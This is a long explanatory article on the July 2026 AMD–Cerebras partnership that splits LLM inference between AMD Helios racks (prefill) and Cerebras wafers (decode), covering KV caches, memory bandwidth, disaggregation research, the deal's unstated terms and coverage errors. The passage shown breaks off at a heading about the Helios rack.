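# The AMD and Cerebras partnership on low-latency AI inference (July 2026)

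## What happens when an AI model answers a request?

On 23 July 2026, the chip companies AMD and Cerebras announced a joint service for running large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. The service splits each request between two machines. AMD's Helios, a cabinet of linked graphics processors, handles the user's prompt. Cerebras' Wafer-Scale Engine, a single processor that takes up a whole silicon wafer, produces the answer. In their press release, AMD (2026) and Cerebras said they expect the pair to deliver up to five times as many tokens per second per watt as Cerebras' hardware would alone. Understanding that figure requires some background on how a machine processes a prompt and generates an answer.

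### From prompt to answer

A language model works on tokens, each usually a short word or part of a longer one. AMD and Cerebras based their performance estimate on Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its model card, Hugging Face's *Kimi K2.6*, lists a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens. Software splits the prompt into tokens from this vocabulary and turns each one into a row of 7,168 numbers. The machine then passes the rows through 61 layers, multiplying them at each layer by the model's parameters, or weights, which are numbers fixed by training. The last layer's output gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the software picks the next token from those with high scores. Running a trained model in this way is called inference.

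The machine first processes the prompt in a stage called prefill. The whole prompt is already available, so all its tokens can go through the model's layers together. Each layer includes a step called attention, which compares a token with the tokens before it and draws information from the relevant ones. Attention uses two sets of numbers for every earlier token, a "key" and a "value". These don't change as the text grows, so the machine stores them in the KV cache, which it creates during prefill, instead of recomputing them.

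The cache is large. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, has 32 layers, and each layer keeps 8 keys and 8 values per token. Each of those is 128 numbers long, at 2 bytes a number:

2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes per token

For a 32,000-token prompt, the cache comes to about 4 gigabytes (GB) per request, according to *Stream2LLM* (2026), a paper on speeding up prefill. In *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, Patel and Singh (2026) give a figure for the earlier Llama 3 8B, which has the same dimensions. At 128,000 tokens, its cache takes 17.2 GB, more than the 16 GB taken by the model's weights. Newer designs shrink the cache. Kimi K2.6 uses a compressed form of attention that Patel and Singh say cuts it to roughly a tenth of what the original design would need.

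Then comes decode, the stage in which the model writes its answer. Prefill has already yielded the scores for the first token. To get the second, the machine has to feed the first one back in, run it through every layer, consult the whole KV cache on the way, and add the new token's own key and value to the store. The third token needs the second, and so on. Nobody can compute the hundredth token of an answer before the ninety-ninth exists, because the ninety-ninth is part of the input. A 500-token answer therefore takes about 500 passes through the model, one after another, however many processors the operator owns. (Speculative decoding softens this a little: a cheaper method guesses a few tokens ahead, and the full model checks the guesses in one pass. Wrong guesses go in the bin.)

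Prefill strains a machine's arithmetic units, while decode strains its memory. In *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, Ma and Patterson (2026) note that operators often run the two stages on different servers, although the KV cache connects them. In this arrangement, called disaggregated inference, one machine does prefill and sends the KV cache to another, which does decode. AMD and Cerebras are proposing to do this with a different company's hardware for each stage.

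### Processors and their memory

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, began as a chip for drawing images. It contains thousands of small arithmetic units that work at the same time, which suits multiplying large tables of numbers. GPUs are now the standard AI chip, and Patel and Singh cite an estimate that they bring in about 80% of revenue from AI processors.

A processor must read data from memory before it can compute with it. Memory bandwidth is the amount of data the processor can read from its memory each second. It matters most in decode, where every new token requires reading the weights and the KV cache again.

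Most data-center GPUs rely on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips right beside the processor. According to Ma and Patterson, a stack of the newest generation, HBM4, can hold up to 64 GB and deliver about 2 terabytes (TB) a second. Nvidia's Rubin GPU has eight stacks. Another kind of memory, SRAM, is on the processor and is much faster than HBM, but each bit takes up far more silicon, so a processor can't fit much of it. Cerebras builds its wafer around SRAM. Shan, Nishball and Quilici (2026), in *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs?*, put the wafer's memory at only 44 GB and its bandwidth at 21,000 TB a second.

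Moving data farther takes more energy as well as more time. Patel and Singh cite figures from an older generation of chips, in which fetching 64 bits from memory outside the processor uses 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, while one arithmetic operation uses a few. Differences in tokens per watt between systems therefore largely reflect how far each one moves its data.

The largest models do not fit on one GPU, so suppliers sell rack-scale systems, in which a cabinet of processors works as one machine. Reiner Pope, a chip designer who runs the startup MatX, describes the typical rack in a blackboard lecture (Dwarkesh Podcast, *Reiner Pope*). It is a few meters tall and holds about 64 processors, and its internal links are about eight times faster than the links that leave it. Power, weight and cooling keep it from getting much bigger. AMD's rack-scale system, Helios, combines the company's Instinct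 GPUs and EPYC general-purpose processors (CPUs) with networking in one rack.

### One user's speed and everyone's output

A user waiting for an answer faces two delays. The first is time to first token, the wait before any of the answer appears. SemiAnalysis' *Time to first token*, an entry in the research firm's benchmark glossary, defines it to include any time in a queue, the prefill, and any transfer of the KV cache between machines. The second delay is the wait between tokens, which is measured by interactivity, the number of tokens per second that one user receives. At 50 tokens per second, a new token arrives about every 20 milliseconds (ms), according to SemiAnalysis' *Interactivity*.

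If the first token takes 2 seconds and the answer is 1,000 tokens long, a user waits about 22 seconds at 50 tokens per second, and prefill hardly matters. At 500 tokens per second, the total drops to about 4 seconds, half of which is the wait for the first token. A slow prefill therefore matters more as decode gets faster. Reasoning models generate a long run of "thinking" tokens before the first one the user sees, so even the initial wait depends partly on decode speed.

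The operator, who pays for the machine, cares more about throughput, which is the number of tokens a system produces per second for all its users combined. Throughput divided by the power the system draws gives tokens per second per watt, the measure in the AMD and Cerebras claim. A machine that produces 1,000 tokens per second on 500 watts achieves 2 tokens per second per watt.

The usual way to raise throughput is batching, or serving many users in one pass. The machine reads the weights once and applies them to every request in the batch. Pope estimates that a token can cost a thousand times more without batching. But each user also has a separate KV cache, which the machine can't reuse for anyone else, and reading it takes time.

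One Nvidia B200 GPU reads about 8 TB a second, so it takes 2 ms to read the 16 GB of weights in Llama 3.1 8B. If every user has a 32,000-token conversation, each user's 4 GB cache adds half a millisecond. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, takes the time for one pass to be the reading time or the arithmetic time, whichever is longer. Reading takes longer throughout this example, so the arithmetic time doesn't affect the result.

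| Users in the batch | Data read per pass | Time per pass | Interactivity (tokens per second per user) | Throughput (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 GB | 2.5 ms | 400 | 400 |
| 4 | 32 GB | 4 ms | 250 | 1,000 |
| 16 | 80 GB | 10 ms | 100 | 1,600 |
| 36 | 160 GB | 20 ms | 50 | 1,800 |

Serving more users at once raises total output, but the gains shrink as the batch grows. Going from one user to four slows each user by a bit over a third and multiplies total output by two and a half. Going from 16 to 36 halves each user's speed and adds only an eighth to total output, which could not exceed 2,000 tokens per second with a batch of any size. The gains shrink this much because each conversation is 32,000 tokens long. At 1,000 tokens per conversation, all 36 users could each get nearly 390 tokens per second. Memory capacity sets another limit, because the weights and 36 long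 caches together occupy 160 GB, and once the memory is full the operator has to turn requests away or make them wait.

Real systems fall well short of these ceilings, especially with small batches. Shan and colleagues explain that a GPU normally runs a model as a long series of small programs, and that starting and synchronizing them takes time that more bandwidth can't remove. Their measurements still show the trade-off between speed and throughput. In one configuration, raising interactivity about tenfold, from about 25 to 260 tokens per second, cut each GPU's throughput to roughly a thirtieth, from about 5,900 tokens per second to 200.

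A throughput figure means little unless you also know how fast each user was getting tokens. SemiAnalysis' *Throughput* notes that a system can lead on total output while running too slowly for a real-time product. AMD and Cerebras say that their estimate compares the two setups at a similar interactivity, but they don't give the figure.

### Models that use a fraction of themselves

Llama 3.1 8B uses all of its parameters for every token, but most of the largest models use only some of theirs. In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain a large set of alternative blocks called "experts", and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. Kimi K2.6 has 384 experts in such a layer. The router chooses 8 of them for each token, and one more expert processes every token. The model therefore uses only 32 billion of its 1 trillion parameters for any given token.

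This saves a great deal of arithmetic but doesn't reduce the memory needed. The next token may need any of the experts, so all of them have to stay in memory. SemiAnalysis notes that Kimi's makers store most of its weights in 4 bits, or half a byte, each. Even so, a trillion parameters take up at least 500 GB, more than ten times what one Cerebras wafer holds.

Batching is also less effective. A single user's token uses about 2% of the experts in a layer. If the router chose at random, a batch of 100 users would use about 88% of them, so the machine would have to read nearly the whole layer. Those reads serve 100 people, so the batch is still worth running. But it takes a larger batch to share the weight reads efficiently, and a larger batch needs more KV caches.

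### The two companies

AMD, based in Santa Clara, California, sells EPYC processors for servers, Ryzen processors for personal computers, graphics chips for games, and the Instinct GPUs that go into Helios. For the second quarter of 2026, AMD (2026) reported revenue of $11.5 billion, up by half from a year earlier, and net income of $2.3 billion. Data-center products brought in $6.7 billion of that revenue, more than twice as much as a year earlier. AMD launched Helios that summer and named Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the customers deploying it.

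Cerebras, of nearby Sunnyvale, makes the Wafer-Scale Engine. It sells complete systems built around the chip, and increasingly it runs them in its own data centers and charges for access. Cerebras (2026) reported second-quarter revenue of $180.1 million, about a sixty-fourth of AMD's, with $126.0 million of it from cloud and other services. It lost $450.5 million in the quarter, mostly because of stock-based pay, but it has enough money for now because its stock market flotation raised $6.4 billion. At the end of June, customers had signed up for $25.4 billion of work that Cerebras had yet to deliver, about 35 years' worth at that quarter's pace.

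## What did AMD and Cerebras announce, and what did they leave out?

On 23 July 2026, AMD launched Helios and presented the Cerebras deal at Advancing AI, its own event. In a joint press release, the two companies called the deal a "technical partnership". The phrase has no fixed legal meaning and could cover anything from two engineering teams sharing documents to a large purchase contract.

The announcement is clearest about the division of labor. Helios handles prefill (a word the companies don't use), and the Wafer-Scale Engine handles decode. The companies describe this as a single workflow, which presumably means that a customer sends one request and gets one answer without managing the handover between the two systems.

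Cerebras plans to install Helios systems in its own data centers and host the combined service there. The companies expect to offer it in the second half of 2026, "initially" through Cerebras Cloud, Cerebras's paid online service. Other sales channels may follow, but the companies name none.

AMD and Cerebras are aiming at coding assistants, live agents and other software where people or programs wait on each reply. AMD limits the combined product to the "ultra-low-latency segment" and says Helios remains the "foundation" for high-throughput and balanced work across the data center. AMD therefore isn't conceding that most buyers of its racks also need a Cerebras wafer.

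### The stated reasons

Lisa Su, AMD's chair and chief executive, argued that inference is becoming so varied that it calls for "a more flexible approach". She said Helios already leads across the broadest range of inference work, and that the partnership means "extending that leadership into the most latency-sensitive applications". If the leadership needs extending, AMD probably would not pitch Helios alone to a customer who wants the fastest possible answers.

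Andrew Feldman, Cerebras' co-founder and chief executive, said that demand for very fast inference was "growing at an unprecedented pace" and that working with AMD would bring Cerebras' speed to more customers.

Feldman gave a fuller explanation on Cerebras's earnings call of 12 August. According to the transcript in Zhitong Finance's *Cerebras Systems (CBRS.US) Q2 Conference Call*, he said that GPUs can't currently compete in the fast end of the market, and that splitting the work lets them do so. Cerebras systems give each user a very fast stream of tokens, but their total output is only moderate, which makes each token expensive. If Helios processes the prompts, each Cerebras system should be able to serve more users at the same speed. Feldman expects that to bring in customers who care more about price.

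### Plans, expectations and promises

In the release, AMD and Cerebras commit to little. They use "will" when describing the design, in which Helios and the wafer "will operate" as one workflow and each "will provide" its part. They use weaker wording for the points a customer or shareholder might want to hold them to. Cerebras "plans to deploy" Helios, and the service is "expected to become available". The gain in tokens per watt is also "expected", at "up to" fivefold, and is based on modeling rather than a running system.

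The legal notices support this reading. AMD lists "expects" and "plans" among the words that mark a forward-looking statement, and it invokes a 1995 US law that shields companies from some shareholder lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong. Cerebras also lists "will", so by its own definition even the firm-sounding sentences about the design are forecasts. Both companies apply the warning specifically to the timing and deployment of the joint product. The risks they list include memory supply and launching products on time for AMD, and finding enough data center capacity and capital for Cerebras.

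Listed companies attach notices like these to almost everything they publish, so these are not evidence of any special doubt. Still, a late launch, or no launch at all, would not have broken any promise made on 23 July.

AMD gave more detail about its other partners. In its main release for the event, AMD (2026) described a plan for Anthropic to deploy up to 2 gigawatts of Instinct GPUs in Helios racks, and reported that OpenAI expected to bring its first Helios systems online in the fourth quarter. The release included one sentence about Cerebras, which mentioned "collaborating to deliver a combined solution" but gave no quantity. AMD also named nine companies that were choosing Helios. Cerebras wasn't one of them, though the list ends with "and others".

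Later statements and coverage dropped some of the hedging. Julie Choi, Cerebras' chief marketing officer, said in a video interview that Helios would arrive in Cerebras' data centers before the end of 2026, and that the two companies expected to start selling jointly by then. SiliconANGLE's article on the interview, *Disaggregated AI inference with Cerebras and AMD* (2026), called this a "production infrastructure commitment", which is stronger than anything in the release. It also presented the fivefold gain as an improvement on "existing solutions" in general, although the companies had compared the combined system only with Cerebras' hardware alone. Two weeks later, Cerebras used firmer language itself, reporting in its August results that it had "stood up" a joint system with AMD, and that this "will be in production in Q4 2026".

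### The missing terms

The announcement left out most of what a buyer would ask about. Three days later, eWeek's *AMD and Cerebras Split AI Inference Between Helios and Wafer-Scale Chips* (2026) noted that the companies had not published prices, a list of supported models, the total cost of ownership, guaranteed service levels or results from a production system. The companies also did not say how many racks Cerebras would install or in which of its data centers. This omission matters because Cerebras had contracted for more than 600 megawatts of capacity across about a dozen sites in North America and Europe.

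#### Who pays whom

The phrase "plans to deploy" leaves unclear who is paying. On the August call, a Barclays analyst asked whether Cerebras buys the Helios racks, puts them in its own cloud and keeps all the revenue, or whether the companies share it. Feldman briefly confirmed the first arrangement.

Based on that answer, AMD's side of the deal looks like a fairly ordinary hardware sale. Cerebras pays for the racks and carries the risk that they sit idle. Feldman gave no purchase price and said more details of the arrangement with AMD would come later. He also said the joint system already had buyers, but didn't name them.

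Cerebras may not buy from AMD directly. Helios is a reference design, and server manufacturers sell the finished systems, according to eWeek. AMD's list of suppliers includes HPE, Lenovo, Supermicro and Sanmina. Sanmina also builds Cerebras' systems, which would make it a convenient choice, but Feldman didn't tell the analysts where the racks would come from.

#### Equity and exclusivity

AMD and Cerebras mention no investment by either company in the other, but an omission from a press release is weak evidence that there was none. Cerebras does use its shares to win business. Wheatley (2026) explains in *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock* that the company issues warrants, which are rights to buy its stock at a set price, to its major customers. But Cerebras is the customer in this deal, so that practice gives no reason to suspect that AMD received shares.

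The companies don't mention exclusivity either, but it seems unlikely that Cerebras has promised to work only with AMD. It has a similar arrangement with Amazon Web Services (AWS), in which Amazon's Trainium chips handle the prompts. Feldman also told analysts that the approach should work with any GPU, and that operators who already own large numbers of GPUs could pair some with Cerebras systems.

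AMD's position is less clear. It had recently bought an inference hardware company, so it had at least one other route to faster inference. When an analyst from the investment bank TD Cowen brought up the acquisition on the call, Feldman replied that a hardware startup takes a long time to get from acquisition to product, and he doubted that data center inference would be the first use for this one. Whether AMD could offer the same kind of pairing to one of Cerebras' rivals is an open question.

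#### The technical gaps

The release contains nothing about how the two machines connect, which is a large omission given the size of the KV cache that Helios has to transfer. For the AWS version, eWeek identified the link as Elastic Fabric Adapter, an Amazon networking technology. In August, Feldman said that Cerebras' systems use standards-based connections that make them simple to integrate with other companies' hardware, but he didn't say which standard the AMD service would use.

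The companies also don't say which generation of the Wafer-Scale Engine they mean. Three weeks after the announcement, Feldman told analysts that Cerebras would unveil its fourth-generation system, the CS-4, the following week. A service that started in the fourth quarter could therefore run on the older CS-3, which AWS is using, the CS-4, or both. The fivefold estimate is ambiguous in the same way, since its footnote refers only to "Cerebras WSE".

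The only model in the release is Kimi K2.6, which appears in that same footnote, and the companies never say that customers will be able to use it. An obvious candidate for the joint system is OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which Cerebras was already serving at 750 tokens per second by August. A Needham analyst asked how revenue would change if Cerebras used Helios racks to serve OpenAI under their existing contract. Feldman talked about the general benefits of higher throughput but declined to discuss the details of the OpenAI relationship.

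Cerebras was similarly sparing in November, when it announced Microsoft as a customer. Wheatley reports that it gave few particulars of that agreement too.

### Errors in the coverage

Several early reports confused which company's hardware does what. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *AMD and Cerebras partner on low-latency, high-throughput AI inference* presents EPYC processors as the main AMD hardware paired with Cerebras' wafer. In their release, AMD and Cerebras mention Instinct GPUs but not EPYC. The headline isn't strictly false, because each Helios rack contains 18 EPYC CPUs alongside its 72 Instinct GPUs. But the GPUs do the heavy computation needed to process a prompt, while AMD describes the CPUs' job as supplying the accelerators with data.

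The same article makes a more serious mistake in its first paragraph, where Tom's Hardware credits AMD's processors with low latency and Cerebras' wafer with high throughput. According to the companies, Helios is the "high-throughput prompt engine" and the wafer provides the low latency. The deal would make little sense with those roles swapped. The article assigns the two stages correctly further down.

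AMD's Helios racks go into Cerebras' data centers and stand beside Cerebras' own systems. TechNews in Taiwan wrongly described Cerebras' chips as going into the Helios racks in its headline, *Cerebras AI 晶片導入 AMD Helios 機櫃 股價揚近 5%* (2026). If AMD were building the chips into Helios, every Helios customer might get one, and Cerebras would be a parts supplier to AMD. Under the actual plan, AMD supplies Cerebras, and only users of the joint service benefit.

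ITPro's *AMD partners with Cerebras for ultra-low latency AI infrastructure* gives the two machines their correct roles but reports that high-volume workloads prioritize "maximum code generation", where the companies wrote about token generation. The error places coding among the high-volume workloads, although AMD and Cerebras list it first among the jobs that need faster responses.

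## Why do reading a prompt and writing an answer suit different machines?

Prefill and decode run the same model with the same weights, but they suit different hardware because they differ in how much arithmetic a processor can do with each piece of data before fetching the next one.

### Operations per byte

Arithmetic intensity is the number of arithmetic operations in a job divided by the number of bytes the processor reads from memory. The comparable ratio for a processor, its machine balance, is the number of operations it can perform each second divided by the number of bytes it can read each second. In an example from *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026), a CPU performs 1 trillion operations a second and reads 50 GB a second, so its balance is 20 operations per byte. If a job's intensity is below 20, the CPU's arithmetic units are idle for part of the time because data arrives too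 slowly, and adding more units won't help. Faster memory won't help a job with an intensity above 20, because the memory can already deliver data faster than the arithmetic units can use it.

The roofline rule expresses this as a formula, given here in words from *RooflineBench* (2026):

speed = the lower of (peak arithmetic speed) and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

At 5 operations per byte, the CPU in the example performs 250 billion operations a second, a quarter of its peak. Plotted against intensity, its speed rises in a straight line and then goes flat at 1 trillion operations a second. The name comes from this shape.

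GPUs have a much higher balance. *When Does Disaggregation Pay?* (Forys, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists Nvidia's H100, a data-center GPU from 2022, at 989 trillion operations a second and 3.4 TB a second of memory bandwidth, or about 290 operations per byte.

Decode for a single user falls far short of this. Llama 3.1 8B stores each weight in 2 bytes and performs two operations with it per token, a multiplication and an addition, so the intensity is 1 operation per byte. An H100 would use about 1/290 of its arithmetic capacity. In prefill, a 1,000-token prompt uses each weight 1,000 times per read, which raises the intensity to about 1,000 and makes arithmetic the limit. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *DistServe* that a single 512-token prompt could saturate an A100, the H100's predecessor, on a model with 13 billion parameters. Beyond that point, adding prompts to the batch only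 made everyone wait longer.

Batching raises the intensity of decode in the same way, but only for the weights. Attention must still read each user's KV cache, and Patel and Singh conclude that it stays bandwidth-bound in decode at any batch size. The overall intensity therefore rises toward a ceiling as the batch grows, and longer contexts lower that ceiling. For the two models and two GPUs in *WaveFront Decoding* (2026), the ceilings were between 1/22 and 1/5 of the machine balance. Batching could have closed the gap only for contexts shorter than about 200 tokens.

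In mixture-of-experts models, memory bandwidth can limit prefill as well as decode when prompts are short. Kimi K2.6 sends each token to 8 of its 384 experts, so an average expert processes one token in 48. At 4 bits per weight, each token contributes 4 operations per byte, so an expert needs about 73 tokens to reach the H100's balance between compute and bandwidth. That takes a prompt of about 3,500 tokens, or several shorter prompts batched together. *FengHuang* (2025), a paper on memory systems for inference, describes this shift toward the memory limit as models become sparser. Even so, decode in Alibaba's Qwen3 reads roughly 100 times as many bytes per operation as prefill.

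### A long prompt and a short answer

Consider a model shaped like Kimi K2.6, with a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active for each token, and 4 bits per parameter. A user sends a prompt of 100,000 tokens, perhaps a large part of a software project, and gets back 1,000 tokens. At two operations per active parameter, the weights require:

Prefill: 2 × 32 billion × 100,000 = 6.4 quadrillion operations

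Decode: 2 × 32 billion × 1,000 = 64 trillion operations

Prefill takes 100 times as many operations, simply because the prompt is 100 times longer than the answer.

Decode has to read far more data than prefill. Each new token needs the KV cache and 32 billion weights, which take up 16 GB at half a byte each. Kimi follows the design of DeepSeek-V3, which stores 576 numbers per token in each layer. With 61 layers and 2 bytes per number, the cache for 100,000 tokens comes to about 7 GB. The machine therefore reads about 23 GB for every token it generates, and 23 TB over the whole answer. In prefill, so many tokens pass through the model that they use practically every expert. The machine has to read all 500 GB of weights, but in principle it can read them just once.

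These operation counts leave out attention, which is too large to ignore at this length. Attention compares a token with all earlier ones, so the work grows with the number of earlier tokens. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on an earlier model with the same basic dimensions, describes dividing attention among 64 "heads", each of which makes its own comparison. According to the report, doubling the heads would raise the total number of operations by 83% at a length of 128,000 tokens. The existing 64 heads must therefore account for about 83% of the total at that length, nearly five times as much as everything else.

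In the example, the average prompt token has only 50,000 tokens before it, so attention adds about twice as many operations as the weights require. Prefill takes roughly 19 quadrillion operations in total. In decode, attention for each new token covers the full 100,000 tokens. Software usually computes this directly on the compressed cache, which takes more arithmetic but avoids unpacking it. That adds about 850 billion operations per token, 13 times the work on the weights. Including attention therefore lowers the ratio of prefill to decode operations from 100 to about 20.

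A server with eight H100s has room for this model and one such request. The roofline rule gives the shortest possible times:

| | Prefill, 100,000 tokens | Decode, 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Operations on weights | 6.4 quadrillion | 0.064 quadrillion |
| Operations in attention | about 12.5 quadrillion | about 0.85 quadrillion |
| Data read | about 0.5 TB | about 23 TB |
| Arithmetic time | 2.4 seconds | 0.12 seconds |
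| Reading time | 0.02 seconds | 0.85 seconds |

Arithmetic takes more than 100 times as long as reading memory during prefill, when the server processes the prompt. During decode, when it writes the answer, reading memory takes seven times as long as arithmetic. Doubling the server's arithmetic speed would therefore shorten only prefill, by 1.2 seconds, and doubling its memory bandwidth would shorten only decode, by almost half a second. This is the basic argument for using a different kind of machine for each stage.

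The times are optimistic, especially for decode, because they leave out the software delays that Shan and colleagues describe. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) uses the same calculation, the combined size of the weights and cache divided by bandwidth, as a lower bound to compare with measured decode times. Prefill software normally splits a long prompt into chunks and reads the weights again for each one. With chunks of 8,000 tokens, this raises the reading time to about a quarter of a second, which is still only a tenth of the arithmetic time.

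Batching reduces the data read per token during decode. If 100 users send requests like this one, each pass reads about 440 GB of weights, or 4.4 GB per user. Every user still needs 7 GB of cache, so the data read per token falls from 23 GB to about 11.4 GB, and no batch size can bring it below 7 GB. For the experts to reach the H100's balance, the batch would need about 3,500 users, whose caches would fill some 25 TB of memory.

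Even with a single user, a server that handled both stages would spend about three-quarters of its time on the prompt. Batching increases that share because it speeds up decode but doesn't speed up prefill when a prompt already saturates the machine. So moving prefill to another machine could free up a lot of time for writing answers, at least when prompts are this long.

### Sharing a machine

Operators who run both stages on the same GPUs usually let new requests join the batch as soon as others finish. A pass that includes a new prompt takes much longer than one that only adds a token to each answer, so it delays the next token of every answer in the batch.

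*Not All Prefills Are Equal* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much processing prompts slows the generation of answers on an H100 running Llama 3.1 8B. With 200 requests in the decode batch, adding one 1,024-token prompt slowed generation by about 48%. With 32,000-token prompts, generation became three to four times slower. Zhong and colleagues found that adding decode work also delays the prompts.

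The usual remedy is chunked prefill, in which the software splits the prompt into pieces and adds one piece to each decode pass. It is also the best argument for keeping both stages on the same machine, because decode alone leaves most of a GPU's arithmetic units idle and prefill can use them.

But chunking only spreads the delay out. In the worked example, each 8,000-token chunk adds about a fifth of a second of arithmetic to a pass, so other users on the server would get only about five tokens per second each until the prompt was finished. Smaller chunks shorten each delay but require more passes, and the machine must reread the cache of all earlier chunks for each new one. According to Zhong and colleagues, the total rereading grows with the square of the number of chunks. A company that sells each user hundreds of tokens per second would struggle to accept these delays.

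Separating the stages can increase throughput even when every machine is the same. Zhong and colleagues tested an A100 GPU on requests with 512 input tokens and 64 output tokens, and required 90% of them to meet latency targets for both the first token and the later ones. A GPU doing both stages handled about 1.6 requests per second. One doing only prefill handled 5.6, and one doing only decode handled 10. Two prefill GPUs and one decode GPU could therefore serve 10 requests per second together, or 3.3 per GPU, about twice the rate of a GPU doing both stages.

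### The first split systems

*Splitwise* (2023) proposed a separate pool of machines for each stage. Its designs achieved up to 1.4 times the throughput of existing clusters at 20% lower cost, or 2.35 times the throughput for the same cost and power. *Splitwise* also found that halving a GPU's power limit barely slowed decode, as you'd expect if the GPU's arithmetic units are mostly idle during that stage. This was early evidence that the two stages might call for different chips, and it is directly relevant to tokens per watt.

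DistServe followed in January 2024 and mainly added a planner that chooses a setup for each stage separately. The planner simulates different ways of spreading the model over several GPUs, then works out how many prefill and decode units will serve the most requests per GPU within both latency targets. In tests on 32 A100s across a range of models and tasks, DistServe served up to 7.4 times as many requests as existing systems, or met latency targets up to 12.6 times tighter.

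Moonshot AI's own serving platform for Kimi, described in *Mooncake* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024), runs prefill and decode on separate clusters built around a shared store of KV caches. The store uses spare memory and solid-state drives in the GPU servers. When a new prompt starts with the same text as an earlier one, the prefill machine loads the stored cache for that part and computes only the rest.

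In an hour of Kimi's traffic, the average request had 8,590 input tokens and only 182 output tokens, which explains why the company cared about prompts. Mooncake handled 75% more requests on replayed real traffic, and its throughput was up to 525% higher in some simulated cases with long prompts. The team tested the design on a stand-in model with the same architecture as Llama 2 70B, so the figures don't measure how Kimi itself performed.

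### When splitting pays

Li and colleagues call disaggregation the standard architecture for inference and note that all major serving software supports it. Studies from 2025 and 2026 show that its gains depend heavily on the traffic.

#### Prompt length

*Beyond the Buzz* (Mitra, Borkar and colleagues, 2025) simulated hundreds of thousands of setups on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. Splitting prompt reading and answer writing between GPUs helped most when prompts were much longer than answers and models had more than about 10 billion parameters. It offered little for small models or long answers. This pattern fits the arithmetic above, but outsiders can't easily check the sizes of the gains because the researchers work for Nvidia, used its private simulator, and published mostly relative results.

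Forys and colleagues simulated eight large models, keeping the answer at about 1,000 tokens and varying the prompt length. They let the simulator choose custom chips for each stage within a fixed power budget. With prompts of 10 or 1,000 tokens, separating prefill from decode reduced throughput for every model. With prompts of 100,000 tokens, the same mix as in the worked example, it raised throughput for seven models and reduced it by 5% for the eighth, DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

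Their results for commercial GPUs are harder to interpret. Splitting helped all eight models with 10-token prompts and seven with 100,000-token prompts, but only four when prompts and answers were equally long. In that middle case, splitting produced between a hundredth and 2.64 times the unsplit throughput. This wide range suggests that the simulator sometimes settled on a poor arrangement, so the GPU results are weak evidence about short prompts.

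#### Latency targets and load

Operators also have to decide which delay matters more. Zuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prefill-Decode Aggregation or Disaggregation?*, simulated 32 A100s serving Llama 2 70B at 12 requests per second. They counted how many requests met targets for both the first token and the average gap between later ones:

| Target for first token | Target for later tokens | Met on shared machines | Met on split machines |
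|---|---|---|---|
| 16 seconds | 60 ms | 7% | 98% |
| 5 seconds | 250 ms | 97% | 42% |
| 6 seconds | 100 ms | 16% | 50% |

Using separate machines to process prompts and write answers works well when answers have to flow quickly and users can wait for them to start. The first token takes longer because only some of the machines process prompts. The strictest target here, 60 ms per token, is only about 17 tokens per second, far slower than anything Cerebras sells. The results suggest that splitting the work would also suit a faster service, but the wait for the first token could be a problem.

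The gap between the two approaches grew as Zuo and colleagues raised the load from 6 to 12 requests per second. On a lightly loaded system, a new prompt seldom interrupts an answer in progress, so using separate machines removes little interference. The operator still has to pay for both sets of machines and move the cache between them.

#### The ratio of machines

A split system works well only if the prefill and decode pools keep up with each other. When prefill falls behind, new requests queue and the decode machines run short of work, as *Tropical* (2026) points out. When prefill gets ahead, finished caches pile up. The right ratio of prefill to decode machines depends on the speed users expect. In simulations by Mitra and colleagues, 3.5 prefill GPUs per decode GPU worked well for slow, high-volume service but poorly for fast answers, while a ratio of 0.5 had the opposite effect.

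*Reasoning Language Model Inference Serving Unveiled* (2025) reports that reasoning models performed worse with separate prefill and decode workers than on shared machines. The test used one worker of each kind, the only arrangement the researchers' software then supported. They attribute the worse performance to the overhead of moving the cache. The fixed ratio probably hurt as well, because reasoning models write long answers, which would have left the prefill worker with little to do.

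In a cluster of identical GPUs, the operator can move machines between reading prompts and writing answers as traffic changes. This is less attractive with two kinds of hardware, because a machine moved to the other task loses the advantage that justified buying it.

#### Long conversations

The case for splitting is also weaker when most of the prompt is already in the cache. This is common in conversations and coding agents, where each turn adds a message or a tool's output to a long history. If the worked example continues with another 1,000 tokens of input and the cache is still available, prefill needs only about 0.3 quadrillion operations, a sixtieth of the original amount. Writing another 1,000-token answer would then take more arithmetic than reading the new input.

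Li and colleagues also found that a 1,024-token follow-up in a conversation with a stored cache slowed other users' answers by about 2%, compared with 48% for a fresh prompt of the same size. Conventional split systems handle follow-ups badly because they send the cache only from prefill to decode. The prefill machine never receives the cache for the answers, so on the next turn it has to process that text again and then resend everything.

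Processing follow-ups directly on the decode machine cut the wait for the first token by 48% to 73% on average in setups where one or two of the four GPUs handled prefill. The benefit was smaller when prefill machines were plentiful. It also slowed later tokens somewhat, so the researchers built a system that decides where to send each follow-up. Agents are among the main uses AMD and Cerebras have in mind, so the amount of new text per turn matters at least as much as the total length of the prompt.

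#### Different chips for different stages

When Forys and colleagues used their simulator to design the hardware, it produced very different chips for the two stages. For the 100,000-token prompts, they also had it split attention from the rest of the model. Most of the chips for attention in prefill could perform 20,000 trillion operations a second but had just 16 GB of memory and 1 TB a second of bandwidth. The chips for attention in decode could perform at most 250 trillion operations a second but had 190 GB of memory and 8 TB a second of bandwidth. The machine balance was therefore about 20,000 operations per byte for prefill and no more than about 31 for decode.

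This supports the principle behind the AMD and Cerebras service, but the simulation did not include anything like a Cerebras wafer. The simulated SRAM chips held 0.1 GB each, compared with the wafer's 44 GB, and the simulator selected high-bandwidth memory for every decode stage.

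## What can a Helios rack and a Cerebras wafer each do?

A Helios rack has about 700 times as much memory as a Cerebras wafer, but the wafer can read its memory about 13 times as fast. These differences explain much of what each machine does well and badly.

### Inside a Helios rack

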